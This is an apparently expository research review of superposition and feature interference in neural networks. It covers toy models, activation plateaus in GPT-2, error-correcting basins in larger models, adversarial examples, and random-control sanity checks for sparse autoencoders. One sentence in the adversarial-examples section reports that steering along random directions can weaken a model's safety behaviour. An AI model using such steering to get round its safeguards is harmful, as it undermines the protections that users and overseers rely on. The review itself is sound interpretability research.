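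The earlier example of "December" and "Christmas" fits this rule. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was 0.2. Words such as "December" supplied much of the rest. Interference improved the output in 81% of the test inputs that contained "Christmas". If "Christmas" appeared in half of the texts that mention "December", the formula would give a best overlap of (1 − 0.2) × ½ = 0.4. A text that mentions "December" but not "Christmas" would then produce an output of 0.4 for "Christmas".

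The network used a ReLU and a negative bias to suppress most such false readings. The words that usually surround "Beatles" raised its reading, and the bias kept the output low when those words appeared without it. As a result, the network could reconstruct "Beatles" fairly well in its usual context but hardly at all when the word appeared alone. Because the reading depended partly on the surrounding words, a detector based on it would tend to miss the word in unusual contexts and might falsely detect it in text that resembles its usual contexts.

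How much a network relies on useful overlap depends on its width and training. Using a ReLU to remove interference requires vectors of length close to 1, so the squared lengths for 10,000 words total about 10,000. The best purely linear arrangement in d dimensions needs a total of only d. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours the linear arrangement. In networks with 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by topic. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

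Both kinds of overlap can occur in one network. At 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a nonlinear readout, and the remaining 5,405 did not reach it with either. Even words that the network reconstructed very poorly lay near others on the same topic. So if the direction for a rare medical term lies near those for other medical terms, that is only weak evidence that the network can tell the term apart from them.

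*Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, which reflects real relationships between features. Features can be related in this way without occurring together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using data in which every pair of cities was equally common. The network still arranged the cities' vectors so that two directions gave their map coordinates. The full network's accuracy was 98%, compared with 93% when only those two directions were kept and 22% when they were removed. Vectors for neighbouring cities are similar because the task requires the cities' locations, not because of chance or correlated inputs.

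### From toy networks to large ones

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mix of neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several, but they were much less certain about the pentagons and other shapes. Later work justified this caution. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated several of the experiments and found that the conditions for superposition changed considerably when they replaced the ReLU with another activation function. Shi and colleagues report that a different training objective produces one large block of overlapping features instead of the small separate shapes in the original networks.

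The toy networks also had to reconstruct every feature in their input, whereas a language model has to predict the next token and can discard anything that doesn't help. A neuron that represents several features also doesn't prove that a network has too few neurons to separate them. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which several features ended up on the same neuron although each could have had its own. The random initial weights favoured the same neuron for all of them, and a penalty on activity, or added noise, kept them there.

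The size of false readings also depends on the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 0.22, so one unrelated feature can produce a conspicuous false reading. In a large model, a conspicuous false reading usually requires many features acting together, unless the features overlap because they are related.

Researchers have since found interference weights in a real, though tiny, language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a model with one layer, 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. The input and output tokens are known exactly, so the researchers could check any connection between them against the training text. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows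 "IN" in the training text, so that weight could only make predictions worse. Its effect on the output was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from "IN", because other contributions nearly always outweighed it.

As in the harder toy experiment, useful and harmful weights were mixed at every size. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the model had about 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 15% was still about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would leave fewer virtual weights.

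## Perturbing trained networks along random directions

The results so far show how large chance overlaps are when a researcher measures them, but not whether the network's later layers respond to them. To test this, a researcher can change an activation vector by a known amount, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the output changes. If small random changes have almost no effect, the later layers must be suppressing them. If the output changes in proportion to the size of the change, interference of a similar size probably affects it too.

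### Moving an activation a set distance

The simplest perturbation, like steering, adds a direction v, multiplied by a length α, to the activation vector h. This changes each feature's reading by α times the feature's overlap with v. In the middle of GPT-2 small, the activation vectors of two different inputs are on average about 82 apart. A perturbation of that length along an isotropic random direction changes a typical feature's reading by 82/√768, or about 3, while one along the feature's own direction changes it by 82.

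A long push also makes h longer. To keep the length fixed, researchers often rotate h through an angle θ towards a direction v that is perpendicular to it:

new h = cos θ × h + sin θ × |h| × v.

Researchers then compare the network's outputs with and without the perturbation. One common measure is the distance between the two activation vectors in a late layer. Another is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities for the next token. For small perturbations, the KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so its curve starts out flat even in a network that suppresses nothing. A flat start is therefore informative only when compared with a control.

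### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, compared real and artificial activation vectors near the start of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token texts. When they rotated real vectors towards random directions, the KL divergence barely changed for the first 40 degrees and then rose. When they rotated artificial vectors, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, it rose immediately. They called the flat stretch around real activations an activation plateau.

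Other experiments found the same pattern. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes regions where small changes hardly affect the output, with boundaries where the output changes sharply. The regions emerge during training and become more distinct as training continues and in larger models. In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim moved gradually from one input's activation to another's. Activations in later layers often changed little for most of the way but switched suddenly somewhere in the middle.

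Heimersheim and Mendel ran their tests because the theory of computation in superposition predicts that networks must suppress interference, but ordinary thresholds can also produce a plateau. In the earlier example, 100 features of strength 1 are present in 4,096 dimensions, and the detection threshold is ½. Rotation doesn't change the length of h, so the noise level stays at 0.156. The strength of each feature present is multiplied by cos θ, which reduces it to 0.77 at 40 degrees and 0.5 at 60. About 96% of these features still exceed the threshold at 40 degrees, but only half do at 60. The number of false detections stays the same, though some are now for different features. Perpendicular features with the same thresholds would also give a plateau, without any superposition.

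A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected more generally that a model that performs well must give similar outputs for similar inputs. Its output should therefore be stable around real activations, but there is no reason to expect this around activations unlike those in training. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't distinguish networks with superposition from those without it. He replied, however, that good performance doesn't explain how the network achieves this stability, which requires some mechanism between the perturbed layer and the output to shrink the change.

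Artificial activations built from SAE latents provide a harder test. If real activations are sums of a few latents, a suitable sum of latents should have a plateau too. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that such sums did not have plateaus like those of real activations, even though they had done well on a different test of sensitivity. Either the latents do not exactly match the network's own features, or real activations combine features in ways that the artificial sums did not reproduce.

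### How the baseline changed the conclusions

Heimersheim and Mendel found that isotropic random directions affected GPT-2 much less than covariance-matched ones of the same length. This is because activations vary much more along some axes than others. Suppose again that one component of a 4,096-dimensional layer holds 10% of the variance. An isotropic perturbation has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length along that component. A covariance-matched perturbation has 10%, so it moves the activation about 20 times as far along that axis. Later layers presumably respond most to the axes along which activations usually vary.

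Heimersheim and Mendel therefore used covariance-matched vectors for their main comparison. They pushed each activation towards either the activation of another real input or an artificial one. The plateau was shorter when the target was real, which they took as a sign that networks are especially sensitive to features. But pushing an activation h towards a target x means moving along x − h, which subtracts the original activation. If x and h are perpendicular and equally long, this direction has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with h. Much of the effect could then come from weakening the features already present.

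Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed this component by moving along the difference between two other activations. They averaged the effects over about two million tokens in a middle layer of GPT-2 small. In order of increasing effect, the directions were:

| Direction | How to construct it | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Every orientation equally likely | Smallest |
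| Covariance-matched mixture | One artificial activation minus another | Larger |
| Real mixture | One real activation minus another, both from other inputs | About the same as the covariance-matched mixture |
| Covariance-matched difference | An artificial activation minus the original | Larger still |
| Real difference | A real activation from another input minus the original | Largest |

Once the original activation h was subtracted, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim added a note to the 2024 post that the earlier result now seemed less convincing. The correction may not explain the whole earlier gap, though, because Heimersheim and Mendel had also seen it with rotations. A rotation discards any component along h, so subtracting h should make no difference there.

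The new baseline also changed two conclusions about SAEs. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction, which suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the result, but found that covariance-matched mixtures generally had effects much closer to those of the SAE errors. The errors had therefore looked unusual mainly because isotropic perturbations have unusually small effects. In the middle layer, the covariance-matched mixtures and the SAE errors had nearly the same effect, while other layers varied considerably.

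Every group of latents that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic random directions. That comparison alone would suggest that SAEs find directions the network uses, but whether latents also had more effect than covariance-matched mixtures depended on the type of SAE and on how many latents it activates per input. Latents from SAEs that activate fewer had larger effects. Latents from SAEs trained to preserve the network's predictions had no larger effects than those from ordinary SAEs, possibly because their directions are closer to isotropic.

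### Whether each feature has its own threshold

A direction can have a large effect without being a feature, because it may lie along an axis of high variance. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) controls for this by comparing two directions with mixtures of the two, after scaling each direction by how far the activation must move along it alone to end the plateau.

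If the network responds only to the total size of a scaled push, an even mixture of two directions ends the plateau at the same distance as either one alone. If each direction has its own threshold, the mixture has to go 1.41 times as far, because only 0.71 of its length lies along each direction. To place real networks between these extremes, let x and y be the two scaled components of the push at which the plateau ends, and fit an exponent p to

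xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

p is 2 if only total size matters, and infinite if the thresholds are fully separate. For an even mixture (x = y), the distance is 2^(½ − 1/p) times that of a single direction. With p = 2, at most d directions can stand out from the rest, which is too few for a network with more features than dimensions, but this limit doesn't apply when p is larger.

The main experiment rotated activations in an early layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B and measured the change in its second-to-last layer. The candidate features included SAE latents, directions found by searching for the largest downstream effect, and 33 contrastive directions, each an average difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". One control, called random differences, averaged the differences between randomly paired real activations, so it had the covariance of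 real activations but no shared concept.

| Directions | Mean exponent p (95% interval) | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| Found by searching for large effects | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 1% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |

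The last column follows from the mean exponents. Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models. The exponent fell steadily to 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones.

This is the most direct evidence that networks treat some directions differently from random mixtures of them, and a covariance-matched control does not reproduce it. But the difference is small. An even mixture of two contrastive directions needs only about 6% more distance than either one alone, whereas it would need 41% more if each direction had its own threshold. The true difference may be larger, because the tested directions only approximate the network's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones.

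A high exponent alone doesn't identify a feature. In preliminary tests, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also accept that plateaus may have another cause. For instance, real activations may lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and later layers may return small deviations to it.

### Attracting regions in larger models

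Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for such a return in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared natural activations from ordinary text with three kinds of artificial ones:

- Norm-matched activations have random directions and lengths like those of natural activations.
- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but not the correlations between them.
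- Gaussian activations have the same mean and covariance as natural ones.

The main measurement was how much a layer, or a block of layers, changes an activation's length. If a layer's output were unrelated to the activation it is added to, the two would be nearly perpendicular, and adding them would make the activation longer. Natural activations grew moderately in most layers, but Gaussian and shuffled ones often shrank. A layer can shrink an activation only if its output points partly in the opposite direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions.

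Finlayson and colleagues tested whether this growth alone could distinguish natural activations from artificial ones. They scored the test by the chance that it ranks a random natural activation above a random artificial one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Model | Gaussian, worst to best layer | Shuffled, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56–0.98 | 0.84–1.00 |
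| OLMo 3 7B | 0.62–1.00 | 0.53–0.99 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.48–0.97 | 0.50–1.00 |

Choosing the best of 13 to 15 layers inflates the test's score only slightly, because chance scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 with 128 activations of each kind. Norm-matched activations were even easier to distinguish because they lay outside the low-growth region.

The Gaussian vectors match natural activations in mean and covariance, yet most layers respond differently to the two. As a random control, a covariance-matched direction is therefore better than an isotropic one, but it still misses structure that affects the network's response.

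A second test used paths between two activations. When both were natural, the output of a few layers changed slowly near each end of the path and quickly in between. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this pattern as a barrier between two basins, regions where the layers draw nearby points together relative to their surroundings. Two artificial activations usually shared one basin, with no barrier. Barrier height separated natural pairs from Gaussian pairs with scores of 0.94 to 0.98, and from shuffled pairs with scores of 0.98 to 1.00.

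Later layers also seemed to move artificial activations towards regions that natural ones occupy. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations partway through Llama, the activations' growth gradually approached the natural rate. Norm-matched activations moved into a low-growth region almost at once, and shuffled ones eventually reached a position in that region typical of natural activations. This doesn't show that the layers restore the right content, because a damaged activation could end up in a natural region that belongs to a different input.

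The best evidence that these regions affect the output comes from steering between languages. Finlayson and colleagues subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia text from the average for Chinese text, and added the difference to Llama's activations on English text. When the difference was added at a fixed strength, some activations overshot the Chinese basin and others fell short. An adaptive method set the strength for each token so that its activation would land in the middle of the basin. The percentages below are for the model's most likely next token, excluding punctuation and other tokens that could belong to either language.

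| Strength of the added vector | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best for each token, chosen with hindsight | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The adaptive method raised the share of Chinese tokens by 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 points on other text, compared with tuned steering. It needs examples to tune the steering strength only in the rare cases where it finds no basin. The location of the basins therefore helps predict the model's output.

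These experiments strongly support the view that networks resist small disturbances, but give weaker support to the claim that this resistance exists to suppress interference between features. Most of the disturbances were large, such as a whole artificial activation or a push from one language to another. Interference is smaller and is already part of every natural activation. The layers may remove it by the same mechanism, but only Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared features with mixtures of features, and the exponents they measured differed only slightly.

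### Unrelated features that shift predictions

Even if networks suppress some interference, enough may remain to affect the output. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this with SAE latents from two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They used a language model to describe each latent, then selected pairs whose descriptions had little in common but whose directions overlapped. Steering along one latent of a pair shifted the next-token probabilities towards words associated with the other. In one example, steering along a latent for surnames made Pythia-70M more likely to continue "In the next week, we will go to" with "Berlin" or "London". Pairs with larger overlaps generally gave larger shifts.

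The overlap alone guarantees a change in the other latent's reading, so the new finding is that the later layers did not cancel that change. Gong and colleagues kept the strength that worked best for each sentence, so the comparison between levels of overlap is more reliable than the absolute effects.

The largest overlaps are far too large to have arisen by chance between isotropic directions. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.044. The group with the largest overlaps started at 0.4, nine standard deviations from zero. In one layer, about 14% of all pairs of latents overlapped by more than 0.1, compared with the 1 to 2% expected by chance. Many of these overlaps must come from the training data or from how the SAE learned its dictionary.

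Some pairs may be related in ways that their descriptions don't reveal. For example, a latent for playing cards overlapped with one for authors of economic studies, one of whom is named Card. Gong and colleagues asked two language models whether the latents were plausibly connected in each of 459,229 strongly overlapping pairs that occur in both small models, and at least one answered yes for 27.7% of the pairs. In a separate test, one of the language models chose the more related of two pairs, matched for similarity of description but not for overlap. It picked the pair with the larger overlap 64.3% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

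To test whether the pattern transfers to other models, Gong and colleagues collected words that strongly activate the overlapping latents in the small models. They put these words before prompts to larger models and counted how often words of a target type were among the 30 most likely next tokens.

| Target and model | Words from high-overlap latents | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Locations, Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 18.2% |
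| Locations, Gemma-2-9B | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Locations, Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| Science, Gemma-2-9B | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| Science, Llama-3.1-70B | 48.2% | 42.2% |

Most of these differences are statistically significant but small. Transfer was reasonably consistent for locations, numbers and science, and weak or inconsistent for the other five types. High-overlap words did worse than random ones for science in Pythia-70M (23.1% against 28.6%) and for numbers in GPT-2. This is a problem for the explanation, because if shared overlaps caused the effect in large models, it should be at least as clear in the small models that supplied the words.

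Gong and colleagues also steered with gradients computed from the words that activate each latent, which had about ten times the effect of steering with latent directions. But this effect depended much less on overlap, and vectors for unrelated latents worked better than those for the target itself, so something other than the measured overlap must account for much of it. The study shows that apparently unrelated inputs can shift predictions in similar ways across models, but it doesn't establish that interference is the main reason.

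Random controls can also have effects, as the percentages for random words suggest. Researchers have found that steering along random directions can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Adversarial examples

Positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel in a random push, but an attacker can choose changes that all act in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 absent features each gain a strength of 0.05 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. If their overlaps are random, together they typically change another feature's reading by 0.025. If the attacker instead picks 1,000 features that all overlap positively with the target, the reading rises by about 0.62, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this kind of interference helps explain adversarial examples.

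*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on toy networks of the same design, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of them with different levels of sparsity, which changes how many features a network represents. For each input, they then searched for the change that would most increase the error, limiting its size to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability to these changes generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but fell temporarily where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

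That dip fits the geometry, because the features in an opposite pair overlap negatively and the ReLU removes the resulting error. Vulnerability therefore depends on the signs of the overlaps as well as the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks represented fewer features per dimension, and in the ones they compared directly, average interference was about half that of a normally trained network. The robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

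The evidence from ResNet18, a realistic image classifier, is less direct because nobody can count its true features. Gorton and Lewis instead used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a stand-in for superposition. SAEs with the same number of active latents reconstructed activations better when the classifier's training had made it more robust. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than less superposition. But robust training might also concentrate the variance on fewer axes, which would make activations easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap less. A strong attack also raised the average number of active latents in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Interference would produce such an increase, but an unusual input could activate many latents for other reasons.

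Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the form of the attacks as well as their success. Their toy network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and picks the class with the most evidence. To make it choose class k instead of class j, the most efficient attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to the dot product of its direction with wₖ − wⱼ, where wₖ and wⱼ are the vectors the network uses to read the two classes. Changing the evidence for a third class therefore helps the attack if that class's direction isn't orthogonal to wₖ − wⱼ.

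Attacks found by a standard search algorithm had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with zero for random changes. Much of that agreement follows from the design, because the algorithm follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two class scores is exactly the predicted attack. A more informative control used as many dimensions as classes. The network then represented the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples.

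The toy networks also suggest that an attack on one model often works on another because the data produces the same overlaps between classes in both. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data almost completely determined the arrangement.

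Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained from scratch, with a narrow layer inserted before the final class scores. For each class that was neither the original nor the target class of an attack, they measured how much the attack changed the class's score and how much the class's direction overlapped with the difference between the target and original class directions. With ten image classes, the correlation between these measurements was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. With 100 classes, it was 0.61 at 20 dimensions and 0.34 at 100.

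The average overlap in these classifiers was close to that of random directions. The mean absolute cosine was 0.61 in two dimensions, compared with 0.64 for random directions, and 0.16 in 20 dimensions, compared with 0.18. But networks trained from different seeds had nearly the same pattern of overlaps, with similar images such as cats and dogs close together. As with the token vectors of language models, an average overlap that matches the random value doesn't show that the directions are arranged at random.

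A narrow layer is an artificial constraint, and a two-dimensional one reduced accuracy on ten classes from 89% to 59%. Stevinson and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers without one. As they increased weight decay, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Compression that arises during training can therefore have the same effect as a narrow layer.

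Adversarial examples may also arise because networks rely on patterns that predict the class but are easy to alter, or because small changes to many pixels add up even without superposition. Attacks on the ten-class networks still succeeded when the final layers had enough dimensions for the class directions to be perpendicular, although the overlaps then predicted little about the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

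## Testing interpretability methods against random controls

The choice of random baseline changed what researchers concluded from perturbing GPT-2, and it matters just as much for methods meant to explain what a network has learned. These methods produce scores, and a score means little without knowing what it would be if there were nothing to find. A random control provides that comparison by replacing one component with a random substitute and keeping the rest of the method the same. Researchers have randomised the network's weights, the directions along which they read it, and the concepts they look for.

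Suppose a method scores 0.90 on a trained network and 0.88 on a network with random weights. The 0.90 is no evidence that the method found something the network learned, because a network that learned nothing scores almost as high. The method may still have found something learned, since the score may be too crude to show a real difference. The result also depends on what the control randomizes. A control that removes more than the learned structure can make the trained network score higher even when the method detects nothing learned. If the control keeps some learned structure, similar scores are weaker evidence against the method.

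### Neurons and random directions

The first such dispute was about neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated single neurons in image classifiers. The images for one neuron often shared a theme, but so did the images with the highest activations along a random direction in the same layer. They concluded that individual neurons were no more meaningful than random directions.

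Clustered data can produce this result by itself. Suppose a million sentences fall into 1,000 topics of 1,000 sentences each, and that along a random direction the topic averages vary twice as much as the sentences within a topic. The highest topic average is then typically about 0.6 within-topic standard deviations above the next, so about seven of the ten highest sentences come from a single topic. Anyone reading those ten would see a theme, even though the direction is random and the network may never use it.

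*Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues, used a count instead of the viewer's judgement. They compared the image regions where a neuron responded strongly with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "dog" or "striped", and counted how many different concepts had a matching neuron. Then they rotated a whole layer at random, which keeps the same information but along different axes. In one layer of the classifier AlexNet, the number of matched concepts fell by about 80%. The neurons in that layer therefore matched more concepts than random directions did, a difference that looking at a few top images had been too weak a test to reveal.

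*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues, showed the same weakness in a language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron shared a clear pattern within one dataset, but often a different pattern in another. Random directions behaved in the same way. The calculation with topics suggests that this happens because a new dataset has new topics, and a different one produces the highest activations.

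### Networks with random weights

The same question applies to SAE latents, and language models now do most of the inspection. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. They compared five versions of each model.

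| Version | How it differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Not at all |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | Random weights throughout, with the mean and variance of each original weight matrix |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | The same, except that the token vectors at the input and output are the trained ones |
| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before training began |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but each token gets a new random input vector every time it occurs |

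The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents from each SAE, based on examples that activated the latent. It then used the explanation to classify whether the highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect classification would score 1.

Explanation scores for trained and randomised networks were much closer to each other than to those for the noise control. This held across model sizes and layers, and the SAEs' reconstruction quality showed broadly the same pattern. On Pythia-1B, a much smaller SAE with only four active latents per token also had explanation scores similar to the standard SAE's, even though it reconstructed activations clearly worse.

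A network with random weights still gives each token the same starting vector every time, and random vectors for different tokens are nearly perpendicular. An SAE can therefore learn one latent per token. The SAEs for the largest Pythia model had 262,144 latents, more than enough for the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One latent from a randomised network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The noise control breaks this link between tokens and vectors, which is why its latents were so hard to explain.

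Critics made this their main objection. Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that a latent for one token is the easiest kind to explain, because "activates on this token" predicts its activations almost perfectly. They also noted that when Anthropic ran an SAE on a randomly weighted one-layer model in 2023, it found many single-token latents, along with others that were active in scattered contexts and that the researchers could not interpret. One commenter had found a latent that tracked position in the text and did not expect to see a similar one in a random network.

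The paper's own measurements support the objection. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, which is zero when a single token accounts for all of the activation. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, as it should if latents there represent more abstract properties. In randomised networks it stayed low. The later version of the paper also compared individual latents in Pythia-6.9B. In the randomised networks, explanations scored worse for latents that responded to more tokens. The trained network also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations, but an average over 100 latents doesn't show them.

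Heap and colleagues changed their conclusion accordingly. In the first version of their paper, they took the result to mean that SAEs give limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. In the later version, they say that the result doesn't show this, and that the mistake is treating a high average score as proof of learned features. The later interpretation fits the evidence better, because some measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. These include entropy and the extra overlap between SAE directions that Borobia and colleagues found only in trained models.

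It is less clear why the activations of a random network suit an SAE so well. Text may already be a sparse mixture of features, and random layers may preserve that sparsity. A linear layer must preserve it, because if h is a sum of a few feature vectors, multiplying h by a matrix gives the sum of those same vectors, each multiplied by the matrix. Alternatively, random layers may create sparsity. Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with ReLUs on two kinds of artificial data: sparse mixtures of 512 features in 256 dimensions, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. At the network's input, SAEs found much sparser descriptions of the mixtures than of the noise, but at its output the descriptions of the mixtures were only slightly sparser. So an SAE can find a fairly sparse description of activations that came from pure noise.

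### Recovering features from artificial data

Randomising the network tests whether an SAE's scores depend on the network's training, but testing whether the SAE finds the right directions requires data with known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated such data using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, with an average of 20 present in each example. They gave the SAEs favourable settings, including the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Chance cannot explain such a match, since the closest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.4.

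The tests covered four types of SAE. The first three differ in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on every input. BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch, so some inputs have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, which is active only above it. The fourth type, Matryoshka SAEs, learns a series of nested dictionaries.

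| Data | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | 99.9% recovered | Almost none recovered, 67% of variance explained |
| Frequencies from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000 | 43% recovered, 71% of variance explained | 7–9% recovered, 71% of variance explained |

The second row is less surprising given that the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK's matches were also the most common features, it recovered the features behind almost all the occurrences, while the other three SAEs recovered those behind about half. Yet all four explained the same share of the variance. Explained variance therefore can't be used to distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one here, as Korznikov and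 colleagues conclude.

Real SAEs may not do as badly. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test, with correlated features, could only be harder, but their test is already harder than a real layer in one respect, because it has more noise. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, the noise level is √(20/100), or 0.45, whereas in a layer with 2,304 dimensions and 160 features present it would be 0.26. At 0.45, even an SAE that read along the true directions and kept the 20 highest readings would pick only about seven of the right features, if all features were equally strong.

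They also ran the four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger benchmark. The average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three. Random directions would give about 0.15. So all the SAEs learned something about the features, but only TopK came close to most of them.

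### SAEs with frozen random parts

A real network has no list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. An SAE has two sets of directions. The encoder's directions determine when each latent is active, and the decoder's are the directions the SAE adds up to rebuild the activation vector. The three baselines were:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns
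- a frozen encoder, whose directions stay random while the thresholds and the decoder learn
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

They trained all of these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072. They measured explained variance and ran three standard tests. For interpretability, a language model described a latent and then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated it. For sparse probing, they picked the single latent that best separated examples with and without a labelled property, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified them. For causal editing, they changed latents to try to alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

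The headline comparison is 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, these scores come from different baselines. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one. For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, in layer 12 of Gemma, the full results were:

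| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

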